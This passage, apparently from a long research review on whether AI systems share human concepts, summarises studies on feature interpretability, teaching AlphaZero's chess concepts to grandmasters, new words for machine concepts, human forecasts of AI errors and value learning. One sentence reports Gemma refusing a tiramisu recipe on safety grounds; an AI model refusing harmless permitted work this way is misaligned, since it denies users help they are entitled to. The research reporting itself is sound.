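| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.19 | – | – |

People understood something about the features of every model, but all four foundation models scored below ViT-B on all three measures. The size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers made the heatmaps with another method, ViT-B still had the highest clicking score, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to just over one.

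Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement. Someone who looks at a few of a model's features and feels they make sense may therefore be wrong about what those features represent.

More capable models were not easier to understand. The correlations between a model's three scores and its accuracy on ImageNet ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and the correlations with its performance at outlining objects ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. But with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could easily fail to reach significance, and these correlations were all negative, meaning that the more capable models tended to be harder to understand. The correlations with a third test, identifying which patches belong to the same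 object, were close to zero.

Representational alignment predicted how well people understood a model's features, but only when alignment was measured on broad categories. Agreement with human similarity judgements on THINGS correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85. On the broad triplets from Levels, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. The scores showed no clear relationship with agreement on fine distinctions or with a model's tendency to rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

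This is some of the most direct evidence that human-like representations are easier to interpret. However, the scores correlated about as strongly, or more strongly, with how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image (0.82 to 0.99). A feature that responds to one small area gives people something definite to point at. The researchers acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the two explanations. They suggest training models on human odd-one-out judgements to make features easier to understand, but did not test this. Running the same experiments on AligNet's models before and after their training would be a good test of the idea.

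Colin and colleagues also suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the conjecture that models' concepts become less human-like once the models exceed human ability. A simpler possibility is that ViT-S and ViT-B learned to predict labels that people had chosen, so their features tend to match things people have names for.

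### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a model has a concept that people lack, people might still be able to learn it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the same system for concepts that were missing from human games.

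They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before moving, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activity along the continuation it chose (*z*⁺) and along ones it rejected (*z*⁻). They then searched for a list of weights, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

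*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Such a *v* is a candidate concept, because it stands for something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected ones. Some plans work by avoiding something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. As the student, they chose a version that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

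The researchers then checked whether the remaining candidates were novel. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it better from the activity on AlphaZero's positions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

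| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to later give up the queen for two lesser pieces, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two afterwards.

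The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure with a concept that involved giving up material for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to stay ahead in material. The researchers suggest that people prioritize material and space differently from AlphaZero, and that this concept may need more examples.

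Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They note that studying AlphaZero's play may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, although players at this level do that routinely. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, as a similar comparison did for the AI student.

Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, they may not have been able to describe them. The researchers never named the concepts for the grandmasters, and found them hard to label without oversimplifying. Their best description of one concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A player can benefit from a concept without being able to state it, but someone checking an AI system's reasons for a decision would usually need to know what the concept is.

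The experiment shows little about the candidates that the researchers filtered out. Many of them probably stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of how many concepts people can't learn. But the filter would also have removed any concept that was useful to AlphaZero and hard to teach, the kind that would worry someone trying to oversee such a system. The search also covered only concepts that a weighted sum of the network's activity can capture.

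### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. It gives the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them to find out where the two differ.

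One objection is that people could describe any machine concept with the words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. A short word is also easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat".

To test the idea, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small open language model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts containing it produced the kind of response they wanted.

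One of the researchers' words was meant to capture which responses Gemma rates highly. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the best and worst. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" or "extremely not" the new word, and Gemma gave these average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This fits its scoring, since refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses.

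In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain such words. They trained words for seven simple traits, such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words moved a newer Gemma model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, and a stronger model condensed its answers into an instruction. Using this instruction in place of the word moved Gemma 83% of the way.

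Some of Gemma's explanations would mislead a person. It gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers, though few people would guess that "lack" could work as a request for brevity. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model.

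An instruction can also produce the right behaviour without being an accurate definition. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with random words or strings of characters. It scored 127%, meaning Gemma's replies were rated even more wrong than the training examples. It is also unclear how well the method would work for concepts that people don't have, because people chose all seven traits and could already describe them.

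### Readable features may not be typical

Researchers tend to publish the features they managed to name, so a list of readable features doesn't show that most features are readable. In 2024, Anthropic reported features of its Claude 3 Sonnet model that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and excessive praise. The largest autoencoder it used had about 34 million features, so even if only one in a hundred were readable, there would be about 340,000 to choose examples from. Anthropic had acknowledged in earlier work that not all of its features were cleanly interpretable.

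Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. They give the model text that activates a feature, and it writes a description, then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other text. The description is scored on how accurate those predictions are. This makes it possible to score every feature instead of a chosen few, but it covers only the first half of the test that Ronge and colleagues use, because a description can predict when a feature is active without showing what the feature does to the output.

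Colin and colleagues reduced the selection problem by choosing features for their importance to the model's decisions, whether or not they looked readable. Their results still depend on the autoencoders, which left between 10% and 29% of the variation in the models' activity unexplained, so even a person who understood every feature would not have a complete account of what the model represents. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, its features closely matched only 50% to 84% of the original ones. Counting only the matched features changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points, so this instability probably doesn't explain the differences between models.

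Ronge and colleagues repeated parts of Anthropic's work on the open model Llama 3.1. They could extract features and use them to change the model's output, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the context and how strongly they changed the feature. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They conclude that the method produces impressive demonstrations in selected cases but is often too unreliable for safety-critical uses, and they recommend concentrating on predicting and controlling models' output.

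## Whether people can predict where an AI will succeed or fail

A user doesn't need to understand a model's features to rely on it safely, as long as they can tell which tasks it will get right. Those who favour human-like concepts argue that such concepts would make these forecasts easier. The argument has four steps:

1. People predict what others can do by assuming that they share the same concepts. If a colleague can define metaphor, you expect them to recognize one in a poem.
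2. People predict AI systems in the same way.
3. The predictions fail where an AI's concepts differ from human ones.
4. An AI that shared human concepts would therefore be easier to predict.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, describes how models often pass one test of a concept but fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but be bad at telling which texts contain one. This is known as "potemkin understanding", a term the paper takes from earlier work.

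*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, September 2025) describes the differences more broadly. People form categories and rules from a few examples, using common sense and ideas about cause and effect, and apply them to new areas by analogy. Most modern AI systems instead extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Because the two learn different things, they respond differently to new cases. When they overgeneralize, for instance, a person may apply a stereotype, while a language model may replace a fact with a plausible invention.

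The paper also describes statistical systems as weak outside the range of their training data. That seems too pessimistic about current models, which can solve open problems in mathematics. But an AI that generalizes well can still surprise people if it generalizes differently from them.

### How people generalize from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people infer where a system will succeed after seeing it succeed or fail elsewhere. They call this the human generalization function.

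Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. It drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of these in each new round. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

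People generalized in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more strongly to mistakes than to correct answers. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

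People made some reasonable inferences that were wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team, which made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act.

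In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared forecasts about AI systems with forecasts about people. Participants knew that the answers came from either a person or an AI, but not which. Their confidence predicted people's performance on the next question better than it predicted the models' performance. This supports the idea that our usual way of forecasting suits people better than machines. However, the experiment covered only chemistry and logic questions, and the human answers came from 15 people.

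### How a more capable model can do worse

Benchmarks give every model the same questions, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues show why this matters with an invented example of two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and always gets a correct answer. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all mathematics. If a third of that user's questions involve single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

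To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight language models. If *b* is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer correctly, the score for a question is

- *b* if the model answers correctly
- *α* · (1 − *b*) if it answers incorrectly

The number *α* is the weight given to mistakes. Someone who uses this weight should rely on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The table shows average scores, scaled so that 1 is the best possible.

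| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most, probably because it answered more of the first questions correctly. This raised people's expectations for the second question, even when GPT-4 went on to get it wrong.

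The differences at the 99% threshold are small. The score there depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and expectations for those were only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would expect, and nobody in the study assigned a model any work. The result is best understood as showing that the effect is possible, not how large it is in practice. The models are all old now, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones. Because newer models make far fewer mistakes on benchmarks like these, a new study would need harder questions.

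### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

If a student fails an easy maths problem, a teacher will reasonably expect them to fail harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make the same inference about AI. They represent the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

*λ* · (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) · (difficulty for the AI)

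If *λ* is 0, the person ignores how hard tasks are for people when judging the AI. If it is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

One study measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests by the share of adults who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem was practically useless for predicting its mistakes.

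Participants relied on how hard a problem was for people when they predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it, though less than when they made predictions about a person. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants' estimates of success were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

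In another experiment, participants chose whether people or the AI would solve problems from an easy set and a hard set. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Participants made 60 choices, learning after each one whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose who would handle a final batch.

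For half of the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. The others saw a "black box" with no human traits. In the final round, 73% of the black-box group made the best choice, compared with 55% of the group with the human-like AI. In the black-box group, 15% wrongly gave the AI everything, compared with 34% of the other group. People apparently predict an AI's performance better when it seems less like a person, although each group had fewer than 60 members.

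Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting and is usually accurate. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is equally useless but much stranger. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable kind.

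### Predicting an AI's choices

People also ask AI systems to make choices that depend on preference and, unlike maths problems, have no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people made nine decisions about money, such as how much to bet or how much to share with a stranger. They then predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to GPT-4o's average choice.

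When people could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. On a risky bet, they staked 32 of 100 tokens on average and expected GPT-4o to stake 36, but it staked only 12. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. More generous participants expected GPT-4o to be more generous, and those who took more risks expected it to take more risks. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

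In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These predictions were considerably more accurate. In the sharing decision, for example, participants expected others to give 24 tokens, and the real average was 20. The researchers don't emphasize the comparison because the groups took part at different times and differed in age and other characteristics.

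Participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI. This probably causes fewer errors when people predict each other, because people's choices tend to be more like one another's than like the AI's.

### When the kind of mistake made no difference

If people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as they do, seeing it fail at easy ones should put them off using it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

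Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the complexity of the diagrams the tool had failed on made no significant difference, with bids averaging 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones.

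This result weakens the argument that AI needs human-like patterns of failure before people will rely on it sensibly. But the experiment measured what people would pay, not how accurate their forecasts were, so it doesn't refute the finding that people expect AI to struggle with the tasks humans find hard. The researchers designed it to detect differences of about five cents, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Failures on simple diagrams also lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did.

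Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on whether a tool's pattern of failure matches what users expected, and partly on how clearly they can see it. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is very unlike a person. In this experiment, both patterns of failure were probably easy to spot, since the failures were all at one end of the range.

### Whether shared concepts would help

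These experiments show that people's expectations of AI are often wrong, but because none of them changed a model's representations, they don't show that giving the AI human concepts would correct those expectations. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained to have more human-like representations, as AligNet does for vision models. If both versions made about the same number of mistakes, but people could predict the more human-like version's mistakes more accurately, that would directly support the argument.

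People's forecasts can also fail for reasons other than a difference in concepts. GPT-4o may well have understood the sharing decision as people did and made a more generous choice. An AI might also have an ordinary concept of a fraction and still miscalculate. A difference in concepts is a more plausible explanation in image recognition, where people and networks often fail on different pictures and independent evidence shows that they rely on different features.

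In at least one setting, however, experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility were a useful guide to AI performance. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, and asked human experts to rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible.

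Making an AI somewhat more human-like could leave some users worse off. He and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of a user who underestimates how much an AI's choices differ from their own. When the difference is very large, even this user notices it and doesn't delegate to the AI. If developers reduce the difference a little, the user may start delegating when deciding for themselves would still be better. A user who judged the difference accurately would never be worse off after the improvement. The model is about choices rather than concepts, but a partial match in concepts could lead users to make the same mistake.

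All of these studies deal with fairly ordinary tasks and choices, so they provide little evidence about whether people could predict how an AI with non-human motives would act on those motives in an unfamiliar situation.

### Teaching, stated confidence and measurement

An alternative is to leave the AI's concepts alone and give people better information about where it fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic theory of uneven AI ability, treats the unevenness as an information problem. It compares an AI to a bridge. The pylons are questions the AI can answer reliably. The spans are the questions in between, where its answers are guesses based on the nearest pylons, and longer spans are riskier.

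Suppose half the bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. An AI's users may likewise meet its weak spots more often than its average score suggests. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the person crossing still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. If users could see the pylons, they could keep to the short spans. The theory assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, and Gans does not test it on real users.

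Telling people where an AI tends to fail can help them work with it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled 30 items with an AI's assistance, and some received descriptions of the groups of items it tended to get wrong. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy in labelling reviews and birds, but not satellite images. With the reviews, the benefit appeared only gradually, as participants learned to use the descriptions. Such specific information may work better than general experience with AI, which made no clear difference to the forecasts that He and colleagues collected.

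An AI could also state how confident it is in each answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of solving each one. The estimates were badly wrong as probabilities but useful for ranking the conjectures, so a mathematician could use them to decide which problem the AI should try first. The study kept only conjectures to which the AI gave at least a 50% chance, so it doesn't show how the AI handles problems it expects not to solve. In *SciPredict*, the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings.

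Developers can also forecast what an AI will do by measuring its behaviour directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a statistical method to estimate a language model's underlying beliefs from some of its responses and then predict its other responses. The method was trained on two subject areas and made predictions in a third. Its predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became significantly less accurate for weaker ones. An AI can therefore become easier for developers to predict as it becomes more capable, even if ordinary users don't find it easier.

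Measurement can also reveal simple regularities. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, cite evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours. By their estimate, the tasks that recent models complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as the ones they complete half the time, which would be roughly three hours for Mythos. A manager can use such a figure to decide which jobs to check more closely, without knowing anything about the model's concepts. But the figure is an average, so the manager can't tell from it which three-hour job will go wrong.

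### Failures that people can recognize

Even good forecasts miss some failures, so people also need to be able to spot failures when they happen. Mineault and colleagues argue that developers should make failures easier to detect and interpret, as well as rarer. They give the example of asking leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but most often set up invalid positions. In one, White was to move while Black was already in check, which the rules of chess don't allow.

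A novice programmer might struggle to code the movable pieces but would at least check that the endgames worked. A reviewer who expects human-like mistakes might therefore look for bugs in the difficult code and never examine the endgame positions. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may no longer make this mistake.

They attribute such failures to "cognitive dark matter", meaning mental processes that shape what people do but leave few traces in the text and images AI systems learn from. One such process is metacognition, the ability to monitor your own work and change course when it is going badly. They propose training AI on records of how people think, including eye movements, brain activity and spoken accounts of solving a problem. They expect the resulting systems to fail less often and in ways that people can anticipate and correct.

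This proposal is more specific than giving an AI human concepts, because a system could group chess positions exactly as people do and still not check its work. It is also largely untested. Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which training on brain recordings improved performance on some tasks, but better performance is not evidence that people found the remaining mistakes easier to spot. Mineault and colleagues also describe copying human thought processes as only one of the paths to recognizable failures. In the chess example, a program that rejected invalid positions would have caught the mistake without changing how the model thinks.

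Shared concepts may matter most after a person and an AI disagree. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and AI can usually work well together if the AI's outputs fit human concepts, however it arrives at them. But if an AI identifies one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another, they need a way to find out why they disagree. The researchers think this requires explanations based on concepts and relationships that both sides can use, and suggest that translating between human and machine reasoning may be possible. If translation works, the AI would not need human concepts itself.

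## Experiments on teaching machines human values and moral categories

Shared concepts may matter more when an AI has to learn what people value. The claim is that a learner whose similarity space matches ours needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner wants the robot to avoid similar actions too, without having to penalize each one.

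### Learning from ratings of actions

To test the claim, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi after the ride, and asking a police officer for directions. One group of 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality.

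The learner was a simple program that never saw the descriptions. It had a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, and each run had two stages:

1. The program learned about 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice.
2. It then chose among the other 25 actions, without learning anything more.

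An action counted as bad if its average rating was below 50. The similarity tables came from 20 language models, and their correlations with human similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The next table shows how this match with human judgements correlated with the program's results. If the claim is right, the correlations should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

| Quality | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
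|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, a more human-like table helped with every quality except difficulty. During learning, however, programs with more human-like tables took more bad actions for morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, although their average reward was higher. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that these programs took far fewer very bad actions. Whether they made "fewer harmful mistakes" therefore depends on whether one counts the mistakes or weights them by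 severity.

Twenty tables is also a small sample. The study reports even some of the weakest correlations as highly significant, which is possible only if repeated runs with the same table count as separate cases. A further test provides better evidence. When the researchers shifted each model's table step by step towards the human one, the results improved for every model.

### Why a similarity-based learner has to benefit

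The program predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings it already knows:

predicted rating = **k**ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **y**

Here **y** lists the known ratings, **K** holds the similarities among the known actions, and **k** holds the similarities between those actions and the new one. If the known actions have nothing in common with one another, this reduces to the sum of the known ratings, each multiplied by its action's similarity to the new one.

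As an example with invented numbers, suppose the program is given people's ratings for stealing a quarter (10) and asking for directions (80), where 50 is neutral. It then has to predict how people would rate refusing to pay a taxi driver.

| How the table groups actions | Similarity to stealing | Similarity to asking for directions | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what they do to other people | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 − 32 + 3 = 21 |
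| By setting, such as getting around town | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50 − 4 + 24 = 70 |

With the first table, the program avoids cheating the driver without having tried it, but with the second it learns that people disapprove only after cheating a driver.

The benefit therefore follows mathematically whenever people give similar ratings to actions they consider similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory of learning from few examples, developed for image categories, makes a similar prediction. Wynn and colleagues also derived that a mismatch in the similarities between known and new actions harms learning more than an equal mismatch among the known actions. The data agreed, and for morality the reward on new actions correlated at 0.77 with the match in similarities between known and new actions, and at 0.50 with the match among known actions.

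In a preliminary simulation, the researchers calculated the "perfect" similarity table from the moral scores that the program had to learn, so the table practically contained the answers. The experiment with human data is more informative because the instructions for judging similarity did not mention morality or any other value. People's general sense of which actions are alike helped to predict nine of the ten ratings, a finding that is as much about people as about machines. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because actions that seem alike can be easy or hard for unrelated reasons. The researchers suggest that difficulty varies too much from person to person.

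A control experiment compared the human table with one based on the number of characters in each description. When the reward was the morality rating, the program took 18 bad actions on the new set with the human table and 438 with the length table. When the reward was the length of the description, the length table did better during learning, so human similarities are not an advantage for every task. But description length is a weak comparison, since there is no reason to expect it to be related to morality. With the same method, a non-human grouping would work just as well if it happened to put actions with similar moral ratings close together.

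The effect was also much smaller for language models that could read the descriptions. Nine such models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose actions from a written list. Most averaged less than one bad action, and the worst averaged about three. A closer match with human similarities correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with bad actions. These models had already learned a lot about what people approve of, so the task left little room for improvement.

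### Inferring values from what people do

People seldom rate their options numerically, so a machine may have to infer what they want by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that a person understands the situation accurately and chooses sensibly. Rane and colleagues argue that the machine also has to consider how the person sees the situation, which they call the person's construal of it.

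Their example of Alice, who may not realize that she can cut through an unlocked building, shows how much this can matter. Suppose an observer watches her buy coffee in three neighbourhoods. In the first, an ordinary street leads to a bakery, and she goes there. In the other two, she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. Assume that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there.

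| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Suppose two observers see the same three trips. The first assumes that Alice knows about the buildings, and so compares only the first two rows. If this observer thought both preferences were equally likely at the start, they are now 90% sure that Alice prefers the restaurant. The second observer considers all four rows and thought them equally likely at the start, and is now 83% sure that she prefers the bakery.

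Rane and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated walkers in small mazes. When the walker knew about the shortcuts, both observers did about equally well. When the walker did not know about the shortcuts and could not reach its preferred goal without them, the observer that considered construals identified the preference correctly, while the one that ignored them was confidently wrong. In that hard case, 70% of 100 human participants identified the walker's real preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the observer that considered construals and 0.76 with the other, but four cases are too few for the difference to mean much.

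The researchers also calculated how costly the error could become. The most that an observer could lose by ignoring construals, in total reward, is

*γ* · *R* / (1 − *γ*)² · *D*

where *R* is the largest reward available in one step, *D* measures how far the person's picture of the situation departs from the truth, and *γ* is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. If *γ* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first part of the formula grows from 90*R* to 9,900*R*. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a small misunderstanding could be expensive when a machine plans far ahead.

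Similar mistakes could arise outside mazes. Someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible, so a machine shouldn't conclude that they don't want it. The mazes were easier than such cases because the researchers told the observer which feature a walker might overlook. In ordinary life, a person might overlook any of a great many things.

In this sense, concept alignment seems to be a precondition for inferring values from behaviour, since an observer that can't represent Alice's picture of the city may draw the wrong conclusion however long it watches. But the successful observer kept its own, more accurate map and also inferred hers. Rane and colleagues argue more broadly that people and machines must align the concepts they use to understand the world. That goes further than this experiment shows, because a machine with very different concepts could pass the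 same test if it also had a good model of ours.

### Moral categories inside language models

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) looked for human moral categories in the representations of 23 language models. Most people would probably see rescuing a drowning stranger as a more typical act of kindness than holding a door open, and see both as far from cruelty. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect how typical different examples were of a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problem.

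The researchers then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Standard training rewarded the intended answers. Representational similarity optimization adjusted the models' internal representations to fit the categories in people's judgements, without training their responses.

| | Training on answers | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned the intended judgements | More modest gains |
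| Structure of moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganized to follow human judgements |
| Resistance to adversarial requests | Worse | Consistently better |

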